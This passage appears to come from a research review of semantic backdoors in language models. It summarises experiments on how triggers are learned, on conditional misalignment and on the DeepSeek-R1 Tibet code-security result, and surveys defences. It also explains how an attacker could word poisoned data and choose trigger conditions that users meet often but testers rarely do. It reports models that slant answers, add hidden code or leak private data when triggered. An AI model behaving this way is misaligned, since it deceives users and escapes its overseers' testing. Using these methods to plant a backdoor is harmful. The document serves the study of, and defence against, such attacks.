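The results rule out the structural hypothesis. With 50 poisoned examples, other standards with a section number activated the backdoor only 17% of the time, while RFCs without one activated it 90% of the time. The model was responding to the letters "RFC" followed by a number. It also depended less on the original citation as the number of poisoned examples grew. New RFC citations activated the backdoor about half as often as the original with 20 examples, and almost as often with 50.

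Llama 3.2 1B, trained on the same data with 25 poisoned examples, learned to respond to a different part of the string, the opening "per" token. In the two models that learned the backdoor, prefixes beginning with "per" triggered it 90% and 84% of the time, compared with 10% and 6% for other prefixes. A nonsense phrase beginning with "perfunctory" worked about as well as a citation, because Llama's tokenizer splits that word into pieces, the first of which is the same "per" token. Prefixes beginning with a capitalized "PER" worked only 8% and 5% of the time.

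Lelle also tried a longer trigger made of common English words. The Qwen model learned several of the trigger's words together, and the backdoor did not spread to any other category of prefix. In one model, replacing the verb with a similar one lowered the success rate only from 82% to 78%, but putting the whole trigger in capitals lowered it to 42%. Lelle suggests that a model needs several words when the trigger has no single rare one.

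These experiments don't refute the argument for semantic backdoors, because every poisoned example contained the same string and the data included no evidence that another standard should count. They do show that when the data leaves the trigger open, a model may learn to respond to a single token, and that token may differ between models.

A model can respond to variants of a trigger without having learned its meaning. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) trained a model with the trigger "James Bond". Reversing the two words greatly reduced the success rate. Replacing "James" with "Jim" or "Bond" with "Bind" also reduced it, but it remained notable. "Jim" is a form of "James", but "Bind" resembles "Bond" only in spelling. Words can have similar embeddings for reasons unrelated to their meaning.

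Some triggers have no distinctive words for the model to learn. In a code model, an attacker could use a particular comment as the trigger, or a structural change such as adding a statement that never runs. The model can learn the comment's words, though a paraphrase may sometimes work too. With a structural change, the model might learn only that the code looks odd and produce the payload for other kinds of odd code. The backdoor would then generalize widely even though the model had not learned the attacker's condition.

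### Conditions that nobody chose

Ordinary fine-tuning also ties behaviour to context, without an attacker. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traced odd behaviour in commercial models to accidental patterns in their training data. Developers assemble this data from separate collections, each with its own formatting and typical phrasing, and the models learn these patterns along with the intended behaviour. For example, a model may reject a true fact when a question presents it in a particular format. The researchers found such problems in Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3.

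Earlier work had found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code can become hostile or deceptive on unrelated subjects, and that mixing in harmless data seems to prevent this. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversation. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to standard questions were misaligned, but this rose to 22.3% when they asked it to format its answers to the same questions as a string in Python code. The trigger was therefore the resemblance to programming.

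In the same study, a prompt's form clearly mattered more than its meaning in one case. Developers sometimes add a prompt during training that presents bad behaviour as acceptable, hoping that the model won't adopt the behaviour elsewhere. Dubiński and colleagues found that this prompt can become a trigger for misbehaviour, and so can prompts with a similar form but the opposite meaning. A model that had learned the prompt's meaning would have responded differently to its opposite.

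### Training data that rules out the shortcuts

An attacker who wants the model to learn a meaning can choose examples that the shortcuts don't fit. Suppose the model has only two features to work with. Let w be 1 if the query contains the usual word and 0 if not, and let m be 1 if the query meets the condition and 0 if not. The model produces the payload when

a × w + b × m > 1

and training sets a and b. If every poisoned query has both features and every clean query has neither, at least four rules fit the data perfectly:

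| Rule learned | a | b | Meets the condition without the word | Has the word without meeting the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 2 | 0 | Normal answer | Payload |
| Meaning | 0 | 2 | Payload | Normal answer |
| Either | 2 | 2 | Payload | Payload |
| Both together | 0.8 | 0.8 | Normal answer | Normal answer |

A model could learn to produce the payload when a query contains a particular word, when its meaning meets the trigger condition, when either is true, or only when both are. Adding poisoned queries that meet the condition but lack the word rules out "word" and "both", because those rules give a normal answer where the data has the payload. Adding clean queries that contain the word but don't meet the condition rules out "word" and "either". Only the rule based on meaning fits all the data. A real model can use many more than two features, so ruling out one shortcut may leave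 another. Varied wordings help because few shortcuts fit all of them.

The published experiments only partly test this reasoning. Liu and colleagues and He and colleagues both varied their triggers, but neither group trained a comparison model on uniform triggers, so their studies don't show how much the variety contributed. The study of activation-matched fine-tuning provides some evidence for the value of clean near-miss examples, which helped its models learn to activate the backdoor only when two conditions were both met. Ordinary clean data may have some of the same effect, which could explain why Yan and colleagues' Python payload rarely appeared in Java answers.

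In an experiment with recipes, clean examples kept GPT-4o from giving misaligned answers to plain questions, but not to questions about the sea. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on recipes in which every fish dish had a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. The safe and harmful recipes had the same form, so the model could not use the recipe format alone as the trigger. The researchers then asked general questions in a plain version and a version about the sea. When 20% of the training recipes were harmful, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the plain versions. Its answers were misaligned 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip rather than a road trip, and 4.3% of the time when the user wanted quick money in the maritime industry rather than in general.

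The maritime question contains neither "fish" nor "seafood", so the learned condition was broader than those words, and much broader than fish recipes. The training data had no safe fish dishes and no harmless texts about the sea, so the model had no examples from which to learn where the condition should end. The rates are low, but they show that the boundary is sharp only where there are clean examples close to it.

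### Two models with the same success rate

A high success rate on reworded triggers does not show that a model has learned only the meaning, because a model can learn to respond to either the meaning or certain words. In an invented example, an attacker wants a payload whenever the user is angry. Model A has learned to recognize anger. Model B produces the payload if the user is angry, but also if a message in any tone contains swearing or capitals.

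| Test messages | Number | Payload from A | Payload from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry, with swearing or capitals | 100 | 97 | 98 |
| Angry, without either | 100 | 93 | 92 |
| Calm, with swearing or capitals | 100 | 4 | 88 |
| Calm, without either | 900 | 2 | 2 |
| **Attack success rate** | 200 | 95% | 95% |
| **False activation rate** | 1,000 | 0.6% | 9% |

Models A and B each produce the payload for 190 of the 200 angry messages and do almost as well when the usual signs of anger are missing. They differ on the calm messages, where A makes 6 errors and B makes 90. Nearly all of B's errors come from the 100 near-miss messages. If the test set had included only 10 of these, B's false activation rate would have been about 1.2%.

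Success on new wordings is also weak evidence that the model learned the meaning if those wordings overlap with the old ones. For example, a new nickname for Joe Biden might still contain "Joe" or "Biden".

Liu and colleagues' surface controls fill in part of this table for their own models, using capitals, repeated punctuation and emoji as the usual signs. Emotional messages without these signs produced the payload 93.1% of the time, about as often as in both invented models. Neutral messages with all three produced it 45.3% of the time, so the real models fall about halfway between A and B. There are still no results in either row for swearing or urgent wording.

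## Who could plant such a backdoor, and who sets it off

Ordinary users will set off a common semantic trigger in the course of their work, so the attacker doesn't have to activate the backdoor themselves, as they would with a secret string. But the attacker also can't control who sees the payload, and the developer's own testers may see it first.

### How often users and testers meet the condition

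Let p be the share of queries that meet the condition. A random query misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent queries all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. So n tests include at least one triggering query with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

The table compares this with the number of triggering queries that a service with a million queries a day would receive.

| Share of queries that meet the condition | Chance that 1,000 random tests include one | Tests needed for a 95% chance | Triggering queries per day |
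|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.996% | about 300 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 63% | about 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 9.5% | about 30,000 | 100 |
| 0.001% | 1.0% | about 300,000 | 10 |

At p = 0.1%, the tester is more likely than not to send a triggering query, but a 37% chance that the tester misses the backdoor may be good enough for an attacker if 1,000 queries a day would trigger it once deployed. The attacker benefits from the difference in scale between testing and deployment, since this service handles 1,000 queries in about a minute and a half. A rarer condition is safer for the attacker but reaches fewer people. A secret string is the extreme case, where neither testers nor users trigger the backdoor by accident.

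The formula assumes that the tests are a random sample of what users ask, and real test sets are not. A maths benchmark, however long, has no questions about politicians, and safety testers send harmful requests far more often than the public does. The best condition for an attacker is therefore one that is common in users' requests but rare in tests.

### Why a triggered test may go unnoticed

A query that meets the condition does not always produce the payload. In Yan and colleagues' main attack, 44.5% of the answers about Joe Biden were negative. If one query in 1,000 concerned Biden, 1,000 random test queries would have only a 36% chance of producing at least one negative answer about him.

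Someone must then recognize the payload. This is easy if it is a fixed sentence that a clean model never writes, but a slant is harder to spot. Clean Alpaca was already negative in 10% of its answers about abortion, compared with 32% after poisoning, so a single negative answer is weak evidence of poisoning. A tester would need about 50 answers on abortion from each model to have an 80% chance of telling these rates apart at the usual 5% significance level. If abortion came up in one random query in 1,000, that would take about 50,000 random queries to each model. The hard part is thinking of the topic, since a tester who already suspected abortion could write the 50 questions in an afternoon.

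Automated scoring can also miss the payload. A benchmark that checks only for correctness gives full marks to a correct answer even if it has an unfriendly tone or an extra line of code.

After release, any user who sets off the backdoor may complain. If one affected user in 10,000 did so, a service with 1,000 activations a day would receive a complaint every ten days on average. Each complaint would look like an ordinary model error on its own, so whoever read them would have to notice a pattern across several.

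### Who is harmed

BrieFool's two payloads, degraded ability and dropped refusals, harm different people. Degraded or biased answers hurt users who asked an innocent question and don't know that the answer is worse than it should be. A payload that puts a flaw in code can also hurt people who run the software but have never used the model.

A backdoor that stops a model from refusing matters only when someone makes a harmful request. The victims are mostly third parties, and the extra harm depends on whether the person asking could have got the same help elsewhere. People who ask how to hurt themselves are an exception, because a refusal would have protected them.

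An attacker who wants harmful answers for their own use would do better with a secret string than with a common condition, such as a request for a short answer. Testers would almost never find the string. But they send harmful requests in bulk to see whether the model answers them, and some of those requests would meet a common condition by chance. If 2% of 5,000 harmful requests also asked for a short answer, the developer would have about 100 triggered cases to examine. A common condition makes more sense if the attacker wants strangers to get harmful answers or wants to embarrass the developer.

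### Suppliers of training data

Yan and colleagues assume an attacker who can add a few examples to the instruction data but cannot control how the developer trains or runs the model. The attacker can publish a dataset and promote it until developers adopt it, or sell annotation services. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain*, which tests how realistic such attacks are for AI agents, also describes contributing to a trusted open dataset as a practical method. An attacker may not even need to alter the dataset directly. Developers train agents on recordings of other agents at work, and an attacker can poison those recordings by hiding instructions in web pages that the recorded agents visit.

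A political campaign might plant a backdoor to make a model describe a politician badly, and a company might target a competitor in the same way. Either would need only a few hundred poisoned examples, whatever the model's size, if Souly and colleagues' result for fixed strings also holds for topics.

The supplier's main difficulty is not knowing whether the developer will use their data, filter it, have another model rewrite the answers, or add honest examples on the same topic, a step that greatly weakened Yan and colleagues' attack. The supplier can test the attack beforehand only on a similar model. Once the developer's model is public, they can query it, and if the attack has failed, they can try again with the next release. A hired annotator also takes a personal risk, because the employer can usually trace an example to the person who wrote it.

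### Publishers of fine-tuned models

Anyone can fine-tune an open model and upload the result to a site such as Hugging Face. An attacker who does this controls all the training data, like the malicious developer in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, and can test the backdoor before release. Their main obstacle is getting people to download the model.

One person can plant such a backdoor cheaply. Mada's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes a one-person demonstration for the security company AISLE that cost about $30 in computing. Mada trained five open models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM to repair security bugs, and to add a harmless line whenever the code belonged to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. All five added the line in all 613 kernel tests and in none of 328 others, which included code from other operating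 systems. They also repaired the bug every time, so a reviewer who checked only the repair would have approved the change. The extra line typically sat a few lines into the function, where it looked like leftover debugging code.

There were no false activations in 328 tests, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.9%. Mada calls the trigger a concept rather than a string and says that the models recognize the kernel from file paths and coding style. Most of the kernel tests used four files that were absent from the training data, but at least two of these came from folders whose names appeared in it. Mada reports no test with the paths removed, or with a kernel path attached to other code, so the models may have learned the folder names.

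A model's publisher can plant a backdoor without poisoned data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons can give a capable agent model a hidden payload. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how both poisoned datasets and poisoned models can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. The danger is greater in agents because they can act on the payload without waiting for a person to copy it.

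### Agents with access to private data

A publisher can also make the trigger more likely to appear in use by choosing the audience. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026), the attacker offers a model as a specialist assistant for one field and uses the field's everyday vocabulary as the trigger. The people who download the model use these words constantly, but the words rarely appear in a general test set.

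The Back-Reveal attack targets agents that can both look up stored information about the user and send requests to the internet. When a query contains the chosen words, the agent looks up personal information and sends it to the attacker in what looks like an ordinary search. The agent still answers the question helpfully, so the conversation shows almost no sign of the theft.

Zhang and Pei tested three open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters across three fields (livestreaming, dementia care and AI courses), using invented user data. Each trigger required one to five keywords anywhere in the same query. The payload appeared in responses to 94.3% to 98.8% of triggered queries and 0.1% to 1.2% of 5,000 general ones.

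A query activates the backdoor because it contains certain strings, so these triggers are closer to the Composite Backdoor Attack than to a topic condition, even though they are called semantic. The false activation rate was measured on general queries, which are easy to tell apart from specialist ones, so it does not show whether the backdoor activates when someone asks about the same field in other words or uses the keywords in another sense.

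Even a low false activation rate could expose the backdoor. At a rate of 0.1%, the formula above gives a 63% chance that 1,000 general tests would cause at least one data theft. But the tester would have to inspect the agent's outgoing requests to notice it, because the answers look normal.

The attack fails if the agent has no stored personal data or cannot contact arbitrary servers. Zhang and Pei acknowledge that centrally hosted services with strict lists of permitted connections are less exposed. They also calculate how much an attacker could extract over a long conversation if the user keeps answering follow-up questions, and they present this estimate as an upper bound.

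### Developers and their employees

A developer who wants a model to favour one side has complete access and needs to deceive only the users. Yan and colleagues point out that such a developer might train the bias into the model instead of writing it into hidden instructions, because users can sometimes extract those instructions and they leave traces in logs. The main obstacles are that many employees see the data and that the company's name is on the product.

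Some deployed models already treat certain political topics differently. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared several models' answers to 100 questions on subjects that are sensitive in China. The answers from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open model, differed significantly from the rest, but they did not differ significantly on 100 questions about contentious American issues. *R1dacted* (2025) found that DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model from the same company, also withheld answers to prompts that R1 censors, though much less often. Most of V3's outright refusals concerned the Tiananmen Square massacre.

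These behaviours have the form of a topic backdoor whose payload is a refusal or an official line. They are easy to find because anyone can guess the topics. A copy of R1 hosted by Amazon did not show the difference on Chinese subjects, so what a user sees can depend on who runs the model as well as who trained it.

An insider is an employee who plants a backdoor without the company's knowledge. They may be able to change both the training code and the data, as Lu and colleagues' turn-number attack requires. They also know which tests the company runs and can choose a condition that the tests don't cover. But colleagues review their work, the company's systems record it under their name, and later training by other teams may weaken the backdoor. Banerjee, writing for the policy newsletter The Substrate, distinguishes ideological bias and basic backdoors from "secret loyalties", a more sophisticated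 kind of sabotage. None of the experiments described so far tests an insider at a real company, so how much these obstacles matter is a question of judgement.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the Tibet result

The best-known example of a deployed model that does worse work under a political condition has no known attacker. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a test of the full DeepSeek-R1 model, run directly from its published weights. CrowdStrike, an American security company, gave the model 50 coding tasks and varied a phrase in the system prompt that described whom the code was for but had no bearing on the task. Without the phrase, 19% of the code had severe security flaws, compared with 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system "based in Tibet".

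The rise of 8.2 percentage points is a relative rise of 8.2/19, or 43%, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%. The model attempted each task five times, so each configuration has 250 responses, and the difference amounts to about 20 flawed programs. Treating the responses as independent, and assuming that the baseline also rests on 250, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.19 × 0.81/250 + 0.272 × 0.728/250) ≈ 0.038

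The difference is about 2.2 standard errors, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 16 points. In a single planned comparison, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time.

But CrowdStrike tested 121 configurations, which allows 120 comparisons with the baseline. If none of the phrases had any effect, about six comparisons would still pass the usual 5% significance threshold. After a strict correction for 120 comparisons, a configuration would need a flaw rate of about 33% to be significant, well above the Tibet figure. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected that CrowdStrike had picked an especially striking case, and noted that the company gave no figures for Taiwan, Hong Kong or other projects in Tibet.

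The size of the effect also depends on the baseline. The Washington Post, quoted in Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors*, reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's code for industrial control systems was flawed 22.8% of the time when the request named no location. If that figure comes from the same experiment as the others, the industrial setting accounts for nearly half of the rise from 19% to 27.2%. Adding Tibet accounts for the remaining 4.4 points, a relative rise of 19%, and with 250 responses on each side, a difference that small could easily be chance.

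The same newspaper report gives a much stronger result. 42.1% of the code was unsafe when the Islamic State was to run the industrial system. The gap between this rate and 22.8% is more than four standard errors if both rates are based on 250 responses. R1 refused 61% of requests for the Islamic State, so the higher rate may be based on about 100 programs. Even then, the gap would exceed three standard errors.

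CrowdStrike probably has the data to settle the Tibet question. Its list of phrases fits a design that combines 12 general settings with nine political ones, counting "no phrase" as an option in each group, and adds 13 named organizations, for a total of 121 configurations. "Based in Tibet" would then appear in 12 configurations, with 3,000 responses between them. Comparing these with the 3,000 responses that had no political phrase could reveal a difference of about two percentage points. The company says that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, made the code significantly less secure, but it publishes neither the combined rates nor the statistical test, so outsiders cannot check this.

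Another language model judged whether the code was secure. It agreed with a human on 91% of 85 sampled responses, which is reasonable, but the remaining 9% is about as large as the effect. Random errors would mostly obscure the difference between configurations. But if the judge's input showed whom the code was for, the judge's biases might have created part of the difference.

In the LessWrong post *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz describes several approaches to reproducing the result, none of which showed the effect. In one experiment the baseline flaw rate was about 85%, which left little room for an increase. gersonkroiz also warns that the original report omits many details and that the post's writers have no security background, so the failure is only weak evidence against CrowdStrike's result.

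Counts of security flaws also vary a lot without any political phrase. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026), researchers asked OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b for code while describing the user in different ways. An automated scanner found 48 problems, nearly all minor, when the description was neutral, and between 34 and 71 with the other descriptions. The highest count is 48% above the neutral one, which is a larger relative rise than the Tibet figure. Even so, the researchers found no systematic pattern.

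### Telling intent from a side effect

CrowdStrike does not accuse DeepSeek of planting a backdoor and considers it unlikely that the company trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training R1 to comply may have taught it to associate certain groups with something bad. Those associations could then have affected its code. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment when the effects of narrow training spread in this way, and experiments by Dubiński and colleagues make it plausible that this happened in R1.

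The experts quoted by Slashdot also considered deliberate sabotage on government orders. Alternatively, they suggested that code from regions such as Tibet might be worse in the training data, either because less experienced programmers wrote it or because somebody had tampered with it. Tampering would make DeepSeek a victim of an attack by a data supplier.

Some details suggest a side effect rather than sabotage. The largest published rise was for the Islamic State, which is not a target specific to the Chinese government. In one of CrowdStrike's examples, a payment program for a Tibetan bank was not valid code, but a saboteur would want the program to run. R1 also refused 45% of requests for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning the answer in detail, and a refusal alerts the user, unlike a hidden flaw. None of this rules out intent, since a developer could train a model to refuse some requests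 and sabotage others.

The effect also appeared, often more strongly, in a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's responses. This suggests that a topic condition can pass from one model to another through ordinary training data, even if nobody selects examples for that purpose. Confirming this would require the rates for the original Llama, which might already have had a similar bias.

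Either malicious activity or a "benign" failure can produce behaviour that looks like a backdoor, according to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). The weights record what the model learned but not why someone chose the training data. To find that out, investigators would need the data itself, versions of the model from before and after each stage of training, or internal messages. Outsiders have none of these for R1.

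A policy brief from FDD (2025), an American think tank, presented the findings as a sign that Chinese open models pose a growing danger of hostile influence and espionage. A Republican congressman told Politico that the findings showed the Chinese Communist Party would use any tool against the United States. Uren thought the technical evidence did not entirely justify that conclusion.

### Confirmed attacks

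As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker poisoning instruction data to plant a semantic backdoor in a model that people were using. The DeepSeek result does not qualify. OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025) lists it in a database of AI incidents and hazards, but entries there must involve a link to harm and need not involve an attacker. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reports that when the result first appeared, Helen Toner of Georgetown University said people had worried about this sort of behaviour "largely without evidence".

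Some reports do not clearly separate attacks from demonstrations. PoisonGPT, a model that spread a planted falsehood and looked like the genuine one on a public site, was a demonstration, but Mada cites it when writing that model poisoning has already happened "in the wild". The Datatech Times' headline *Pillar Security exposes BadEngram backdoor in open-weight LLMs* (2026) could mean either that Pillar Security found the backdoor or that it built it.

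The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. Banerjee makes the general point that the most successful sabotage never becomes public, because victims don't want to admit to it and attackers have no reason to advertise. Most developers also keep their training data private, so a user who noticed a pattern of slanted answers could seldom trace it to a poisoned example.

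## How defences fare when there is no string to find

Many defences against backdoors work by finding or erasing an odd string. A trigger based on meaning has no such string, so the defender has to look for some other trace of the backdoor. Which traces they can look for depends on what they can inspect. A developer has the training data, someone who downloads an open model has only its weights, and a customer of a hosted service has only its answers. Each defence also assumes something about how backdoors work.

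| Defence | What the defender needs | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | The training data | Poisoned examples look odd or poor |
| Defensive poisoning | Control of training | The attacker's trigger and the defender's own triggers work alike inside the model |
| Trigger search | The weights and knowledge of the payload | The trigger is a short string |
| Consistency fine-tuning | The weights | Triggered inputs disturb the model's internal activity |
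| Dummy backdoor | The weights and knowledge of the payload | Backdoors with the same payload work alike |
| Token comparison | A second model | The payload's words are much likelier in the suspect model |
| Activation matching | The weights and a second model | Triggering queries are rare in ordinary text |
| Paired prompts | Only the answers | The tester can guess the condition |

### Starting from the training data

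A filter can remove only the examples that stand out. Yan and colleagues' quality filter caught slanted answers that were visibly worse than honest ones, but it let through much of the praise for Biden. The instructions in poisoned examples can also look ordinary. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 to pick out the poisoned prompts from several attacks. It flagged nearly all of those with a rare word in them and 40% to 70% of those from two subtler attacks. It flagged only 5% to 8% of those written by their AutoBackdoor agent, which uses natural phrases such as "fast food".

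The agent had in effect practised for this test by revising or discarding any example whose trigger looked awkward. A real attacker could do the same. A judge would have even less to notice if the trigger were the topic of the question itself, with no added phrase.

A developer who can't find the poisoned examples can try to cancel their effect. In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, Kim and Lee (2026) do this with defensive poisoning, in which the developer plants harmless backdoors of their own. The developer adds a few made-up triggers to the training data, pairs each with a meaningless string of words, and trains as usual. In a second stage, the developer inserts the same triggers into 128 clean examples and trains the model to answer these normally. If x_d is an instruction with a defensive trigger, y the proper answer and y_d the meaningless one, this stage raises the ratio

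π(y | x_d) / π(y_d | x_d)

where π is the probability that the model gives an answer. If the model processes all triggers in a similar way, unlearning the known ones should also weaken the unknown one.

Kim and Lee found some evidence of this similarity. They measured how each kind of trigger shifted the model's internal activity, and how much of that shift lay in the two main directions of the shifts caused by the other kind. The overlap averaged 25% when the payload was rude answers and 37% when it was refusals, compared with 0.1% or less for random directions.

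The triggers in the main experiments were a rare word, a fixed sentence, a sentence structure and the style of text rewritten by GPT-4o. Across two models and both payloads, the defence cut the attack success rate from between 36% and 96% to at most 3.7%. It moderately reduced performance on clean instructions. Qwen3-8B followed 77% to 89% of them correctly after the defence, compared with 90% for an unpoisoned model.

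None of those triggers is a topic or a generation condition. Kim and Lee report the same trend for a more natural trigger with a meaning of its own, but the method may not work as well on topics. Its defensive triggers are two-letter strings that, like "cf", look out of place in a sentence, whereas a question about Joe Biden contains nothing out of place.

The number of defensive triggers also matters a great deal. On the small Qwen3-1.7B, with rude answers as the payload, four triggers reduced every attack's success rate to 0.5% or less. With one trigger, the sentence-structure attack still succeeded 99% of the time, and with six, the four attacks succeeded between 39% and 97% of the time. Kim and Lee suspect that too many triggers teach the model to respond to anything unusual. A developer who doesn't know the attack could not directly check whether they had chosen the right number.

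### Searching the weights for a trigger

A defender who has only the finished model can still search for inputs that produce the payload. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested such searches in *ToxScreen* on roughly 800 backdoored models they made from six open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Their defender has the weights and knows which payload to look for, but has neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model, and doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor.

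The triggers were a single token, a phrase about the current year, a set of names for Joe Biden, a Gen-Z style of writing, and a person as the subject of the query. The payloads were dropping refusals, taking a very negative tone, labelling harmful requests as safe, and showing hostility towards one person. Poisoned examples made up 10% of the training data for most models. Hughes and colleagues also trained a clean model for every backdoored configuration, using the same data without the poison.

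The first method tried was gradient-based search, which starts with a few arbitrary tokens, uses the model's gradients to estimate which replacements would make the payload more likely, and swaps tokens step by step. None of the three versions tested recovered a planted trigger. The searches found jailbreaks instead, because many strings can break a model's refusals and nothing in the method favours the attacker's trigger.

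A much simpler method did better. The researchers added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary. They inserted each candidate into about 150 test prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the payload appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

The abstract describes this look-up as recovering the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective. But the researchers made the defender's task much easier by using a list that was certain to contain the trigger and inserting each candidate at the position used in training. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so 24,000 random ones would include a particular token only 19% of the time. A defender could test the whole vocabulary with about five times as much computation. For a two-token trigger, however, there are about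 16 billion candidates (128,000²), and testing each on 150 prompts would require generating about 2.5 trillion answers.

A high rank can also be meaningless. In one Qwen3-4B model, the trigger ranked first, but 97% of random tokens also made the model label harmful requests as safe. In another, the trigger for dropped refusals ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model this easy to jailbreak is suspicious even if the defender never finds the trigger.

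To separate triggers from jailbreaks, they also measured how far a model's tendency to refuse depends on the input and the weights together. If B is that tendency, θ the weights and x the input, their measure σ₁ is the largest singular value of the matrix of second derivatives

∂²B / ∂θ ∂x

σ₁ is large for a request that the model refuses. A planted trigger seems to make the computation bypass the part of the network that handles refusals, and σ₁ drops. When the researchers kept only the candidates that reduced σ₁ to 80% of its normal value or less, they discarded most of the jailbreak strings but kept nearly all the planted triggers. This filter helps sort a list of candidates, but the trigger must already be on the list.

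### Names, aliases and a person as the trigger

Names for Joe Biden were used to test whether a backdoor extends to a name it was not trained on. The poisoned prompts contained names such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe", and the test prompts contained "Joe Biden", which never appeared in training. This is a weak test of rewording because "Joe" and "Biden" had each appeared separately in the training names.

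In a Llama-3.1-8B model with this backdoor, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also made the model drop its refusals, with success rates of up to 97%, although the attacker never intended them as triggers. The model had learned something like "prominent American politician". The size of the effect is uncertain, because the median random token produced the payload 53% of the time in a Llama-3.1-8B model trained to drop refusals. The σ₁ measure still supports the finding, since these names reduced it to 14–22% of its normal value.

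Yan and colleagues' attack on Biden hardly changed the answers about Trump, whereas the backdoor in *ToxScreen* leaked to prompts that named him. The training data may explain the difference. The clean examples in *ToxScreen* were the poisoned requests without a name, so the model could tell the two apart by the presence of any politician's name. Clean examples that named Trump might have stopped the leak.

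A trigger defined by topic is still hard to find by token search. In one version of their attack, Hughes and colleagues trained models to be hostile whenever a query concerned Elon Musk. With the strongest backdoor for each of the six base models, 55% to 100% of answers about Musk were negative, compared with 0% to 3% of answers to inputs without the trigger. The training prompts referred to Musk by several names and descriptions, so there was no single string to recover. The researchers consider this the stealthiest attack in their collection because a defender who doesn't already suspect the target has nothing to search for.

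Their assumption that the defender knows the payload is also less meaningful here than for the other attacks, because a defender who knew that the payload was hostility towards Musk would already know the trigger. A defender who knew only that the payload was hostility towards somebody could replace the list of tokens with a list of public figures and ask the model about each.

Ordinary benchmarks may help reveal a backdoor. Some backdoored models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, differed from a clean model's by up to 10 percentage points, while average scores across four benchmarks stayed within about 2.5 points. But He and colleagues saw hardly any change on TruthfulQA after their attack. The comparison also requires a clean model fine-tuned on the same data, which the defender in Hughes and colleagues' setup doesn't have.

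### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender might instead try to damage the backdoor without knowing its trigger. In pruning, the defender deletes parts of the network in the hope that the backdoor occupies a small, separate part. Hughes and colleagues found some support for this with backdoors that make a model stop refusing requests. Removing half of the attention heads reduced the backdoor's average success rate from about 21% to 10%, and the model kept around three-quarters of its score on the MMLU knowledge test.

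Pruning worked less well against the negative tone. Similar cuts reduced its success rate from 46% to 26% but also lowered the MMLU score from 0.58 to about 0.44. Removing 90% of the network reduced MMLU to the level of guessing and made the negative tone more common, at 61% to 81%. A change of tone therefore seems to be spread through the network about as widely as general ability.

*CROW* (2024) introduced a gentler method, consistency fine-tuning. A model's internal activity changes fairly steadily from layer to layer when it processes a clean input, but a triggered input can cause abrupt changes. CROW fine-tunes the model to make these changes more even. It is reasonable to assume that a nonsense word forced into a sentence will cause abrupt changes, but an ordinary question on the attacker's topic may cause no more than any other question.

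Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, tried an approach related to Kim and Lee's. The defender plants a backdoor with a known trigger and the payload they fear, then trains the model to answer normally when that trigger is present. If backdoors with the same payload share some internal mechanisms, removing the dummy should disable the hidden one too. Unlike defensive poisoning, this method can be applied to a finished model.

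To check for shared machinery, Iwahana and colleagues calculated the average change that a trigger t makes to the model's activity at layer l:

TAC_l(t) = average over x of (h_l(x with t) − h_l(x))

In the middle and later layers, the changes for two triggers of the same type, such as two writing styles, had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0. For triggers of different types, the similarity was 0.6 to 0.8. Part of this similarity may come from the answers, since all the triggers led to the same kind of output.

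The next table gives the attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B for a backdoor that makes the model fail to refuse harmful requests. The dummy trigger was a made-up word.

| Hidden trigger | No defence | Fine-tuning on refusals | CROW | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 84% | 58% | 76% | 1% |
| Shakespearean style | 93% | 88% | 91% | 7% |
| Sentence structure | 78% | 24% | 77% | 2% |

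GPT-4o's ratings of the model's general quality did not fall. Mistral-7B's rating did drop, from about 4.6 to 4.1 out of 10, when the researchers treated it after training. The success rates are a little rough because they come from 99 test prompts and a search for refusal phrases, but the gap between the last column and the others is far too large for that to matter.

The method depends on the defender guessing the payload correctly. A dummy backdoor that made the model insult the user did not reliably remove one that made it stop refusing requests. The defender could plant several dummy backdoors with different payloads, but this risks harming the model.

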